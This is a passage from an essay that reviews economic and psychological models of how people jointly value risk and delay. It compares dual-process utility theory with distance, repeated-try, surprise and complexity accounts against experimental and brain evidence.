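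For the same reason, the timing of the draw matters. If the draw for the €12 takes place on the payment date, the gamble is worth €7.21 today and the sure €9 is worth €6.90. If the draw takes place now, the person weights the odds and the doubt separately, and the gamble's value drops to €6.30, so they take the sure €9. Epper and Fehr-Duda cite several studies in which many people preferred to learn the outcome of a money gamble late. Schneider's formula does not include the date of the draw.

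### How tight is the link?

If doubt causes declining impatience, we should be able to learn about a person's attitude to risk from their choices between dates. Halevy originally claimed that declining impatience and the common ratio effect imply each other, but Saito's *Strotz Meets Allais* (2011) showed that one direction is false. In Saito's version, special impatience about the present goes with the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to certain outcomes, while impatience that keeps declining goes with the common ratio effect.

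A 2015 correction, also titled *Strotz meets Allais*, showed that even special impatience about the present need not imply the certainty effect. The implication holds only if the impatience appears for every unit of time. This is probably because delays of whole periods involve only the probabilities s, s², s³ and so on, where s is the chance of still receiving a reward after one period. If s is 0.8, choices over such delays don't show how a person weights a 90 percent chance. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) then fully characterised the links in both directions.

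When a plan includes several payments, people in the theory weight the odds of whole payment streams, as Schneider's System 1 does. The 2017 experiment by Andreoni and colleagues counted against this, but Lampe and Weber (2021), in *Intertemporal Prospect Theory*, found support for it. Each member of a representative sample valued 48 lotteries with payments today, in three months and in six months. Weighting the odds of each stream's present value predicted the answers better than weighting the odds date by date, for every set of curves they tried. They also note that the 2017 participants saw nearly identical lists one after another, which encourages people to repeat their answers. I find the newer experiment more convincing because its design did not favour either method in advance.

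Stakes are a more serious problem. The formula does not make s depend on x, so it cannot explain subendurance, in which people wait for €100 but take a risk for €5. It also has the same conflict between the magnitude and peanuts effects as a separable model, because it is one whenever an option involves only stated risk or only delay.

### Adding odds and delay into one distance

Baucells and Heukamp's *Probability and Time Trade-Off* deals with stakes by changing one term. Low odds and long delays both make a prize feel further away, and the two distances add up:

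V = exp(−(−ln p + cₓ × t)ʳ) × v(x)

The term −ln p is the distance due to risk, cₓ is the distance that each period of delay adds, and an r below 1 makes each further step of distance matter less. If cₓ is the same for all prizes, this is the uncertain-future formula with ρ at 1 and Prelec's curve as w. Baucells and Heukamp instead let cₓ fall as the prize grows.

A 10 percent risk adds a distance of 0.105. If a month's delay adds 0.15 when the prize is €5 and 0.08 when it is €100, people take the risk for €5 and wait for €100, whatever r and v are. The magnitude effect also follows because cₓ falls as the prize grows, so the value function can be chosen to produce the peanuts effect instead. This is the only single-formula account that explains all three effects of stakes.

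But the model makes cₓ fall with the prize in order to fit the data. If delay is a risk of non-payment, it isn't clear why a promise of €100 should be safer than one of €5, and one might expect people to break larger promises more often. Epper and Fehr-Duda object that without the falling rate, the model cannot explain why delay makes people more willing to gamble. Their objection seems too strong for options with one prize, because the two formulas are then the same and the calculation for the €9 and €12 applies unchanged.

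Gambles with several prizes are harder to model. Wall, Chapman and Hemmer (2018), in *Risky Intertemporal Choice with Multiple Outcomes and Individual Differences*, found in pilot work that when every prize is positive, the distance model makes risk affect discounting only if it weights each prize separately. But separate weights lead to absurd values. With r at 0.65, the model values a gamble with equal chances of $100, $101, $102 and $103 at $118, more than the best prize.

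Wall and colleagues recruited 18 people online, dropped two who failed attention checks, and gave each person 120 choices between a sure sum today and options with different prizes, odds and dates. A model of random guessing fitted five people's choices best. For most of the others, the distance model and a separable model fitted about equally well, with either way of weighting the prizes. The estimates of r were close to 1. When r is exactly 1, exp(−(−ln p + c × t)) equals p × e⁻ᶜᵗ and the two models are identical. Wall and colleagues conclude that people do not treat risk and delay as one distance. I think the experiment was too small and too noisy to show this. When they simulated people with an r of 0.95, they could not tell which model had produced the choices.

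The psychology behind the model also has problems. Maglio and colleagues (2013), in *Distance from a Distance*, reported that people who already see something as distant become less sensitive to further distance of any kind, as an r below 1 implies. But *Distance from a distance* (2019) reported systematic failures to replicate the effect and argued that theories of psychological distance are too loosely specified to give economists precise predictions. If the effect is not real, the formula could still be right, since choices between gambles and dates support a low r directly, but it would lose its independent support.

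### Waiting for the coin to land heads

The psychologist Howard Rachlin and colleagues proposed the reverse translation in 1991. A person facing a gamble imagines playing it again and again until they win. The odds against winning, Θ, equal the average number of losses before the first win, which is 1 for a coin toss. If each try takes a time g, a gamble is like a wait of g × Θ, and hyperbolic discounting at a rate k gives

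V = A / (1 + k × g × Θ) = A / (1 + hΘ), with h = k × g

For an option that is both risky and delayed, the natural step is to add the stated delay D to the imagined one, which gives a value of A / (1 + kD + hΘ). This formula can produce Keren and Roelofsma's reversal. With k at 0.03 a week and h at 2, a certain 110 guilders in four weeks is worth 98 guilders today, so the person takes 100 guilders today instead. If each payment has only a 50 percent chance, the 110 is worth 35.3 guilders and the 100 is worth 33.3, so the person waits for the 110.

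Białaszek and colleagues tested other ways to combine delay and risk. Their additive models subtract a loss for delay and a loss for risk from the full amount. With a monthly k of 0.1 and an h of 2, a coin toss for $100 in a year is worth minus $21, although the person can't lose money on it. Their multiplicative models divide the amount by (1 + kD) and by (1 + hΘ), usually with an exponent to adjust the curves. These models fitted better for 95 percent of the people choosing between gains and about 81 percent of those choosing between losses. A single exponent for both delay and odds was mostly enough. However, none of the ten models added the two waits together, as the most literal form of Rachlin's idea would.

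In their more revealing second experiment, they asked 66 students what probability of winning 1,500 zloty was as good as a certain 1,500 zloty after various delays. The typical answer was about 50 percent for a five-year wait and 22 percent for a twenty-year wait. If risk is a wait for repeated tries, four times the delay should mean four times the odds against winning, so the answer for twenty years should be 20 percent, very close to what the students gave. If delay is a constant risk of non-payment, the answer should be 0.5⁴, or 6 percent, and pure impatience in addition to that risk would make it lower still. The distance model also predicts 6 percent, because the prize, and therefore cₓ, never changed.

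Some of this gap could come from careless answers, since the procedure started at 50 percent and random choices would keep the estimate near there. A defender of delay as risk can also drop the assumption that the risk is constant. If people don't know how reliable a promise is, each year it survives suggests it was a safe one, so the risk of losing it seems to fall with time. For one natural distribution of possible risks, the chance of survival is exactly hyperbolic and the prediction for twenty years is also 20 percent. Chan and Toyoizumi credit this idea to Peter Sozou, and to Myerson and Green. Dual-process utility theory can also match the answers if System 2 supplies a quarter of the value of an immediate 1,500 zloty and System 1 discounts by 2 percent a month. But subendurance required System 1 to discount by more than 28 percent a month.

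The students' answers fit Rachlin's proportions but give little support to his explanation. If a coin toss feels like a five-year wait, each imagined toss must take five years, and nobody pictures a coin toss that way. The formula also implies that if the next toss came in ten seconds, people would value a coin toss for $100 at almost $100, which is hard to believe. In its simple form, it makes a person either cautious at all odds (h above 1) or a gambler at all odds (h below 1), so nobody should both turn down a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning and buy a lottery ticket. An exponent below 1 on Θ removes this problem. The effects of stakes remain a problem, since larger prizes should make people more willing to gamble if they make them more willing to wait.

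### Imagining what could go wrong

Chan and Toyoizumi also treat delay as a series of moments at which a reward might be lost, but replace probability weighting with anticipated surprise. A person imagines events unfolding one step at a time. Each step changes what they expect to receive by some amount z. Good surprises count as zᵃ and bad ones as −b|z|ᵃ, with a and b both above 1, so large bad surprises matter most. If S is the average total surprise and is negative, the option is worth

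V = expected value / (1 + m × |S|)

where m sets how strongly surprise affects value. In one of their examples, the risk of loss is 3 percent per step, a is 1.6, b is 3 and m is 10. The first step of delay then cuts a reward's value by 47 percent and the thirteenth cuts what is left by 6 percent. The first cut is so large because the reward was almost certain, so losing it would be a big disappointment.

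The model's main attraction is that the same person can be more or less patient under risk, depending on how they picture the order of events. They might treat the stated odds as a separate draw, as with an operation that could fail, or blend them into the general risk of waiting, as with the chance of a heart attack. With the settings Chan and Toyoizumi use for this comparison, a delay of four steps leaves a certain reward with 47 percent of its immediate value. After the same delay, an even chance of the reward keeps 74 percent of its immediate value if the person pictures a separate draw, but only 41 percent if they blend the odds into the risk of waiting.

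They think people asked to name a price simplify the problem to the second picture. Nobody seems to have checked which picture people form, though an experimenter could do so simply by describing the draw as a separate event or as part of the wait.

The result also depends on Chan and Toyoizumi's assumption that surprises from the general risk count three times as much as surprises from the stated odds. By my calculation, with their other settings and even odds, blending makes people less patient only if this ratio is above about 1.4. If both kinds of surprise counted equally, both pictures would make people more patient, and the model would no longer explain the conflict.

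Chan and Toyoizumi set every reward to 1 and leave out losses because their formula has problems with other values. When an option's expected value is negative, the formula reverses the effect of surprise, so an unpleasant surprise makes a loss seem better. When the expected value is zero, surprise has no effect, so people should be indifferent to a coin toss that wins or loses $1, which most people reject. When rewards are large, surprise outweighs everything else. And because the model treats delay as another risk, changing the stakes cannot move patience and caution in opposite directions. They suggest that people might enjoy looking forward to large rewards, which would add a separate source of patience, but the model does not yet include this.

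### Hard sums instead of strange tastes

The last account denies that the anomalies reveal preferences. Working out the worth of a 10 percent chance of $25, or of $25 in ten months, takes effort. People who aren't sure of the answer may settle for something in the middle. One simple way to write this, for illustration, is

perceived share = 0.7 × true share + 0.15

The rule pulls the true share, the fraction of a prize that an option is really worth to the person, towards one half. It does not apply to a certain, immediate payment, which needs no calculation. A 10 percent chance gets a weight of 22 percent and a 90 percent chance gets 78 percent, which looks like probability weighting. For a person who really discounts by 5 percent a year, the first year of waiting seems to reduce the prize's value by 18.5 percent and the second by only 4 percent, which looks like declining impatience.

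The rule even reproduces the guilder choices. Under it, 110 guilders in four weeks are worth 93, less than an immediate and certain 100. If both payments have only a 50 percent chance of being paid, the later one is worth 55 and the sooner one 50. If both are instead delayed by another 26 weeks, the later one is worth 91 and the sooner one 83. In the last two cases, the sooner payment loses its advantage because its value also has to be calculated.

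In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested the idea for gambles using "deterministic mirrors". The mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 is 10 percent of $25, paid for certain, so it carries no risk and is worth exactly $2.50. Yet participants showed apparent probability weighting for mirrors, often as strongly as for the gambles, and apparent loss aversion where they could not lose anything. Those who made these mistakes with mirrors also tended to show the same patterns with gambles. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Oprea make a parallel argument for delays using immediate payments that shrink step by step, as the value of a delayed payment would.

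Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) dispute Oprea's finding about gambles. They found that 75 percent of the participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and that these people's answers accounted for the similarity between gambles and mirrors. These people also chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The people who made no mistakes typically valued the mirrors at their expected value and treated the gambles differently. Participants also found the mirrors harder to understand, with error rates of about 68 percent for mirrors and 39 percent for gambles, so some of them may have mistaken a mirror for a gamble.

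Oprea replied that the correlation between the two tasks is just as strong among people who made no mistakes. Both sides could be partly right. If careful people value mirrors correctly but still weight the odds of gambles, difficulty cannot be the whole cause of probability weighting, though the correlation suggests it is part of the cause. Weighting still need not always be an error, since a real dislike of risk could involve some of the same mental processes as bad arithmetic.

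The mirrors are a problem for dual-process utility theory, but they don't refute it. Both of Schneider's systems should value 10 percent of $25 at $2.50, whatever θ is, because the payment is certain. If ordinary people don't, then System 1's weighting curve might describe how intuition handles fractions in general, with or without risk. The formula would still hold, but there would be less reason to think that the curve comes from strong feelings about gambles.

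### Where dual-process utility theory stands apart

The accounts make such similar predictions about the famous reversals that those choices can no longer distinguish them. The table shows their predictions for changes that could distinguish them. It assumes a power value function and, for dual-process utility theory, Prelec's curve and a System 2 that is not risk-averse and does not discount delayed outcomes.

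| Account | Guilder choice at 10% odds instead of certainty | 1% chance of a prize or a sure sum above its expected value, both a year later | Prizes 100 times as large | Riskless mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain future | more patient | chance gains appeal | no change | valued correctly |
| Psychological distance | more patient | chance gains appeal | more patient | valued correctly |
| Repeated tries, waits added | more patient | chance gains appeal | no change | valued correctly |
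| Anticipated surprise | depends on the picture | not covered | not covered | valued correctly |
| Complexity | more patient | chance gains appeal | no change | same anomalies |
| Dual-process | less patient | sure sum gains appeal | more patient, more willing to take good gambles | valued correctly |

The first two columns are the most useful, because Schneider's predictions there conflict with those of nearly all the other models. In the uncertain-future model, delay makes long shots more attractive. With the 1 percent weekly risk used earlier, a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 6.7 percent when payment is immediate and 10.7 percent when it is a year away. Someone choosing between a sure €8 and a 1 percent chance of €100 would therefore take the €8 if payment were immediate and the long shot if payment were a year away. In Schneider's model, delay always moves the choice towards System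 2, which prefers any sure sum above €1 to this long shot. An experiment with a few small chances and two payment dates could therefore distinguish the two theories.

The existing evidence leans slightly against Schneider on this point. In a 2011 experiment cited by Epper and Fehr-Duda, Abdellaoui, Diecidue and Öncüler attributed people's greater willingness to take delayed risks to changes in probability weights, as the uncertain-future model requires. Reddinger's workers also showed less present bias as the odds fell to 10 percent, although in Schneider's model less present bias is not quite the same as patience.

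The effects of stakes point the other way. People become more patient when more money is at stake, and only the psychological distance model and dual-process utility theory predict this. In Baucells and Heukamp's distance model, the effect of delay depends on the size of the prize. Schneider's dual-process theory needs no extra assumption because its two systems already value money differently, but the same mechanism wrongly predicts that people take more risk with large gambles that have a higher expected value. The distance model can avoid this error because its value function allows people to become more cautious as prizes grow.

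## Do the same people avoid risk and waiting, and does thinking style explain it?

Accounts in which delay feels like risk, or risk like delay, predict that people who dislike waiting also dislike gambles. Dual-process utility theory predicts a more complicated link. The table shows what three options are worth today to people with a low and a high θ, assuming u is the square root function, System 1's discount factor is 0.8 a month and Prelec's r is 0.5.

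| Option | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in three months | $71 | $95 |
| 50% chance of $100 now | $36 | $47 |
| 1% chance of $100 now | $1.29 | $1.11 |

People who rely more on System 2 are more patient and more willing to take 50-50 gambles, but less willing to take long shots. If people instead treat a risky bet as a wait to win over repeated tries, patient people should be more willing to take long shots too.

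### A weak link between risk and delay

*Delay discounting and risky choice* (Johnson, Bixter and Luhmann, 2020) combined 32 correlations from 26 studies published between 1999 and 2015. Each study measured how steeply a reward lost value for each person as the delay grew and as the odds lengthened. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.75, with a pooled value of 0.25, or between 0.21 and 0.27 when the studies were weighted in other ways. Because each study reduced a person's attitude to risk to one number covering all odds, the pooled figure cannot show whether the correlation differs for long shots.

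Johnson and colleagues conclude that the correlation between risk aversion and impatience is positive, as a single process would predict, but too weak to support one. They compare it with the correlation of 0.23 that an earlier meta-analysis found between intelligence and patience, which nobody supposes are the same process. The positive sign also counts against a general trait of impulsiveness, because impulsive people should be both impatient and fond of gambling, which would make the correlation negative.

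A weak correlation between avoiding risk and avoiding waiting may not mean that they are separate processes. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, 171 people answered two questionnaires about waiting, one for money and one for food, and their discount rates correlated at only 0.26. If a weak correlation were enough to show separate processes, waiting for money and waiting for food would be separate processes too.

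The link was also stronger in studies that mixed questions about risk and delay (0.49) than in those that kept them apart (0.21). Mixing may encourage people to answer both kinds of question in the same way, but four of the five mixed studies also paid real rewards, so either feature could explain the difference.

Later results vary just as much. Delay and probability discounting correlated at 0.60 among 51 patients in *Motivational and myopic mechanisms underlying dopamine medication-induced impulsive-compulsive behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, but at 0.04 across the whole sample in *Reward-Related Decision-Making in Current and Past Disordered Gambling*. The largest survey, the Global Preference Survey that Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covered 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that patient people were somewhat more willing to take risks.

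Using the same value function for risk and delay is enough to produce a weak positive link, even without a shared process. In an earlier example, two people had the same discount rate, but the one with a linear value function valued $100 in a year at $45 today, and the one with a square-root function valued it at $21. If both also have the same Prelec curve, with r at 0.65, they value a coin toss for $100 at $45.50 and $20.70, so the second person looks both more impatient and more cautious.

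Some more direct evidence suggests that people connect delay with risk. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment by Bixter and Luhmann in which people chose faster when they saw the delays before the odds than when they saw the odds first, as if thinking about delay had prepared them to think about risk. Other researchers found that people who doubted that delayed rewards would arrive discounted them more. But they stated their doubts after making their choices, so they may have been justifying those choices.

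### How much of the link do noisy measures hide?

Measurement error makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × accuracy of measure 1 × accuracy of measure 2

where accuracy is the correlation between people's estimated and true values. Timothy Ballard, Ash Luckman and Emmanouil Konstantinidis calculated this kind of accuracy for eleven models of intertemporal choice in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*. They simulated people with known parameters, had them answer real questionnaires, and tried to recover the parameters from the answers. With a popular 27-question survey, the accuracy of the two simplest models was between 0.33 and 0.51. With 380 choices it was between 0.85 and 0.98.

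The meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.25 between measured attitudes to risk and delay. This implies a perfect correlation between the attitudes themselves if each measure correlates 0.5 with the attitude it measures, but a correlation of only 0.31 if each measure correlates 0.9.

Repeated testing narrows this range. The correlation between two administrations of the same test is roughly the square of its accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.5 would produce a retest correlation of 0.25. Johnson and colleagues cite higher three-month retest correlations, 0.45 to 0.75 for delay and 0.54 to 0.86 for risk. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* (Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues, 2023) also found moderate stability for both over three sessions. With the figures Johnson and colleagues cite, the true correlation between delay and risk would be between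 0.31 and 0.51, which is higher than the observed correlation but well below the 1 expected if both measured a single trait.

It could be higher still if the same questions lead people to make the same mistakes twice, since stable mistakes raise the retest correlation without making a test more accurate. Ballard and colleagues found some reason to suspect this. They estimated each of 37 people's parameters separately from three sets of questions, each designed to elicit a different effect. Only 21 of the 111 correlations between estimates from different sets were distinguishable from zero. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations.

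These problems matter even more for θ. Of the eleven models, the one most similar to Schneider's formula averages two discount rates, and its weight on the impatient rate corresponds to 1 − θ. Its parameters were among the hardest to recover in all three experimental designs, and the weights estimated from different sets of questions were not reliably correlated. Comparing people's θ would require a long set of choices designed for that purpose, with everyone measured on the same scale.

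### Do reflective people choose as System 2 would?

The usual alternative to estimating θ is to give people a test of thinking style. Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005) introduced a test of three questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Of the 3,428 people who took the test, mostly American students, 33 percent got nothing right and 17 percent got all three.

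The table compares these two groups on some of Frederick's hypothetical choices. The columns for the two systems, which are not in the paper, use the parameters from the start of this section and treat "this month" as now.

| Choice | System 1 prefers | System 2 prefers | Took the later or riskier option, none right | Took it, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month | $3,400 | $3,800 | 35% | 60% |
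| $100 now or $1,100 in 10 years | $100 | $1,100 | 47% | 57% |
| $100 or a 75% chance of $200 | $100 | gamble | 19% | 38% |
| $100 or a 75% chance of $150 | $100 | gamble | 10% | 34% |
| $500 or a 15% chance of $1 million | gamble | gamble | 31% | 60% |
| $60 or a 1% chance of $5,000 | gamble, narrowly | $60 | 19% | 32% |

The top four rows match the predictions of Schneider's model, but the last two don't. Both systems strongly prefer the chance of $1 million, so nearly everyone should take it at any θ, yet most low scorers took the $500. In the last row, high scorers should be more likely than low scorers to take the $60, but they gambled more often. That difference could be chance, but Frederick found the same tendency across five gambles that were worth less on average than the sure sum. High scorers took them 31 percent of the time and low scorers 19 percent, although a risk-neutral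 System 2 would refuse all five.

Sex could explain part of this, because men generally took more risks and made up two thirds of the high scorers and one third of the low scorers. But when Frederick analyzed men and women separately, high scorers in both groups were still more likely than low scorers to take the 75 percent chance of $200.

The link with patience is weaker than it appears in the first row. It shrank for delays of several years and disappeared when people chose between a 30-minute massage in two weeks and a 45-minute massage months later. Across all the choices about delay, the correlation between test score and patience was only 0.12. Frederick suggests that reflection mostly helps people notice reasons to wait, such as the 280 percent annual interest implied by the offer of $3,800. A person could act on that reason without having a second, more patient set of preferences.

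Dohmen and colleagues (2010) also found that German adults who did better on short cognitive tests were more patient and more willing to take risks. Burks and colleagues (2009) tested 1,000 trainee truck drivers, and Schneider quotes their finding that the people with the highest skills made choices "just shy of risk-neutrality", while more cautious and more risk-loving people both scored lower. A nearly risk-neutral System 2 would produce this pattern, but so would lower scorers using simple rules. Always taking the sure sum makes a person look extremely cautious, and always going for the biggest prize makes them look extremely risk-loving.

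It's also unclear whether these tests measure a style of thinking. The bat-and-ball question takes some arithmetic as well as a willingness to question your first answer. Two studies in *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* separated these abilities and found that numerical skill explained the test's link to patience and risk-taking, while reflection added nothing. This is a problem for Schneider's interpretation of θ as a thinking style.

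### Does the model really predict no link with present bias?

In 2014 Bradford and colleagues found that more patient people did better on the reflection test, but that present bias was unrelated to the score. Schneider counts both results as successes for the model, because in it patience rises steadily with θ, while present bias appears only when both systems influence the choice.

The second prediction depends on people's values of θ. The next table, which uses the same parameters as before, shows the sum now that is worth as much as $100 in one month, and the sum in 12 months that is worth as much as $100 in 13 months. The ratio of the two sums measures present bias, and a ratio of 1 means there is none.

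| θ | $100 in month 1, valued now | $100 in month 13, valued in month 12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $65 | $71 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | $69 | $90 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | $88 | $99 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | $98 | $100 | 0.98 |

Present bias is strongest when θ is around 0.01 and weakens on either side. If everyone's θ were between 0.1 and 0.5, reflective people should be less present-biased, so the model would predict a correlation. The model predicts no correlation only if people's θ values fall on both sides of the peak. They may, but Bradford and colleagues' result does not establish this. A one-system model with separate parameters for patience and present bias also allows the two to have different relationships with reflection. Noise could also hide a correlation, since researchers infer present bias from the difference between two uncertain discount rates.

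### Errors that look like caution

Andersson and colleagues (2016) argued that the link between ability and risk aversion comes from mistakes. Suppose a price list offers an even chance of $300 against sure sums that rise from $0 to $190 in steps of $10. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble in 15 of the 20 rows and is indifferent in one. If that person answers a fifth of the rows at random, they will take the gamble about 14.4 times on average instead of 15.5, and will look about $11 more cautious than they are. If the sure sums run from $100 to $290 instead, the same rate of random answers makes them look about $9 more fond of risk.

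Andersson and colleagues gave people two lists of choices between gambles. People with lower cognitive ability chose more randomly, which made them seem more risk averse on one list and more risk-loving on the other.

*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. It was −0.10 in tasks where answering at random looks like risk aversion, and about zero in the others. The cognitive reflection test gave the same results as IQ tests, although its correlation should have been stronger if thinking style explained risk aversion.

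The average seems solid, but the explanation for the differences between tasks relies on some odd classifications. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues use the $300 list from Dohmen and colleagues as an example of a task in which random answers look cautious, but in their data they classify Dohmen and colleagues' list as one in which random answers look risk-loving.

Random errors also cannot explain Frederick's results. If two groups have the same preferences but one is noisier, the noisier group's choices should be closer to 50–50. Only 10 percent of low scorers took the 75 percent chance of $150, compared with 34 percent of high scorers, so the supposedly noisier low scorers were further from 50 percent. In the choice between $3,400 and $3,800, the two groups were on opposite sides of 50 percent, which noise cannot produce either. The groups must differ in their preferences or in the rules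 they follow. A single system could produce this difference if its value function or discount rate varied from person to person.

### Distraction, haste and slow answers

Correlations cannot show that deliberation changes preferences, so experimenters have tried to disrupt deliberation. In 1999 the consumer researchers Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. People memorising seven digits chose the cake more often than people memorising two. Schneider cites this result and later experiments in which a memory task made people more cautious about small gambles. Both effects are consistent with a drop in θ.

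However, distraction might produce the same changes by making people answer price lists more randomly. Sebastian Olschewski, Jörg Rieskamp and Benjamin Scheibehenne tested this in 2018 by estimating preferences and noise separately, with and without a memory task. For both risky and intertemporal choices, the task mainly made people less consistent and had little effect on their underlying preferences. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) compared people who did 60 to 90 minutes of demanding mental work with a control group who watched relaxing videos. They describe fatigue as destabilising preferences, which is also closer to noise than to a shift in one direction. Results with money may not carry over to cake, where the temptation is physical.

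Response times offer another test. In a large study of Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio choices, Ariel Rubinstein found in 2013 that slow responders were more likely to take the option with the higher expected value. Adele Diederich and colleagues have built this idea into two-stage models, in which evidence for each option accumulates first according to System 1's preferences and then according to System 2's.

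In Baucells and Heukamp's choice between €9 and an 80 percent chance of €12, System 1 prefers the €9 by 0.84 units and System 2 prefers the gamble by 0.60. Suppose System 1 works for one second before System 2 takes over, and there is no noise. The €9's lead grows to 0.84 in the first second, then shrinks by 0.60 a second and reaches zero 2.4 seconds after the start. Someone with a deadline of 1.5 seconds therefore takes the €9, while someone with three seconds takes the gamble. After T seconds, System 2 has been working for (T − 1)/T of the time, so θ is in effect 0.33 at the shorter deadline and 0.67 at the longer one. An experimenter can therefore change θ by changing the deadline, rather than treating it as a fixed trait. As such a model predicts, Lisa Guo, Jennifer Trueblood and Diederich found in 2017 that time pressure increased framing effects, in which people choose differently when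 the same gamble is described as a gain or a loss.

People with a single valuation system can also change their choice when given more time, if they lean one way before they look at the numbers. For example, someone might start with a lead of 0.6 for any sure sum and then gather evidence for the gamble at 0.4 a second. They would take the €9 if they had less than 1.5 seconds, and the gamble if they had longer. Varying the sure sum under extreme time pressure could tell the two models apart. Hurried people should take €1 as readily as €9 if haste only exposes a general lean towards certainty, but less readily if System 1 is valuing the options.

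Slow answers on their own are poor evidence of deliberation, because people also slow down when two options are almost equally good. Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2015) reversed the link between speed and selfishness in a sharing task by changing how attractive the options were. Peters and D'Esposito (2020), in *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule*, found that a model with one valuation for each option reproduced both choices and response times. It correctly predicted a median of 91 or 92 percent of people's choices, for both delayed rewards and gambles. They did not fit a two-stage model for comparison.

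### Two systems in the brain

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported brain scans of students choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Reward-related areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was available immediately. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active for all choices, and relatively more so when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues interpreted this as an impatient system competing with a patient one.

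Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered a simpler interpretation in 2007. Most people value immediate rewards more, so an area that tracks value will respond more to them. They scanned people choosing between $20 now and larger delayed sums, and found that activity in the supposedly impatient areas rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed sum, at every delay. If these areas belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's valuations did.

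This counts against McClure and colleagues' map of the brain more than against Schneider's formula, which averages the two systems' values into a single number, V, that some part of the brain could track. But Schneider also suggests that θ might reflect the strength of connections in prefrontal areas relative to those in the emotional limbic system, and brain evidence is relevant to that suggestion.

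Injuries are more informative than scans because they can show what a brain area contributes. Peters and D'Esposito compared nine people who had damage around the medial orbitofrontal cortex with nineteen healthy people. The patients were more drawn to immediate rewards and took more risks. If this area were the source of impatience, the damage should have made them more patient. A lower θ would have made them more impatient but also more cautious, except about long shots. Nine patients are very few, but the result fits neither a single process nor a single θ.

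The patient system in McClure and colleagues' model has better support. Bernd Figner and colleagues reported in 2010 that briefly disrupting the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses led people to choose immediate rewards more often but did not change how attractive they rated the rewards. This suggests that the area helps people act on a preference for waiting rather than creating that preference. The result fits Fudenberg and Levine's model of costly self-control better than a model that averages two values.

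### Are there two systems at all?

The main objection to dual-process theories is that the features they assign to each system do not always occur together. Gideon Keren, whose experiments with Roelofsma are among the results Schneider set out to explain, made this argument with Yaacov Schul in 2009. System 1 is supposed to be fast, automatic, emotional and unconscious, and System 2 slow, controlled, logical and conscious. But a skilled chess player can find a good move quickly, and an anxious person can worry slowly and deliberately. If the features can occur in any combination, there is no reason to sort them into two systems. Keren and Schul also argued that the theories are too vague to refute.

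Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich replied in 2013 by dropping most of the list from their definition. They prefer to speak of two types of process, distinguished by whether they need working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while reasoning with it. Speed, emotion and logic often accompany one type or the other but do not define it. This makes the theory easier to defend, since fast logical thinking no longer counts against it.

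The defence doesn't help Schneider much. Dual-process utility theory needs the kind of bundle that Evans and Stanovich gave up, because one θ controls patience, the curvature of the value function and the weighting of odds together. A process that doesn't use working memory needn't be impatient or overweight a 1 percent chance. Schneider could keep the formula and drop the psychology, treating V₁ and V₂ as two parts of one valuation, but then a reflection test or a memory task would have no particular bearing on θ.

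The working-memory definition does at least suggest an experiment. If a memory task lowers θ from 0.5 to 0.1, a person should become less patient, more cautious about coin tosses and more willing to take long shots, as in the table at the start of this section. If the task only adds noise, the share choosing each option should move towards 50 percent. An experimenter could choose questions where the two predictions are opposite, such as a choice between a coin toss for $100 and a sure $50. Only a minority would take the toss even when rested, so noise should make distracted people take it more often, while a lower θ should make them take it less often.
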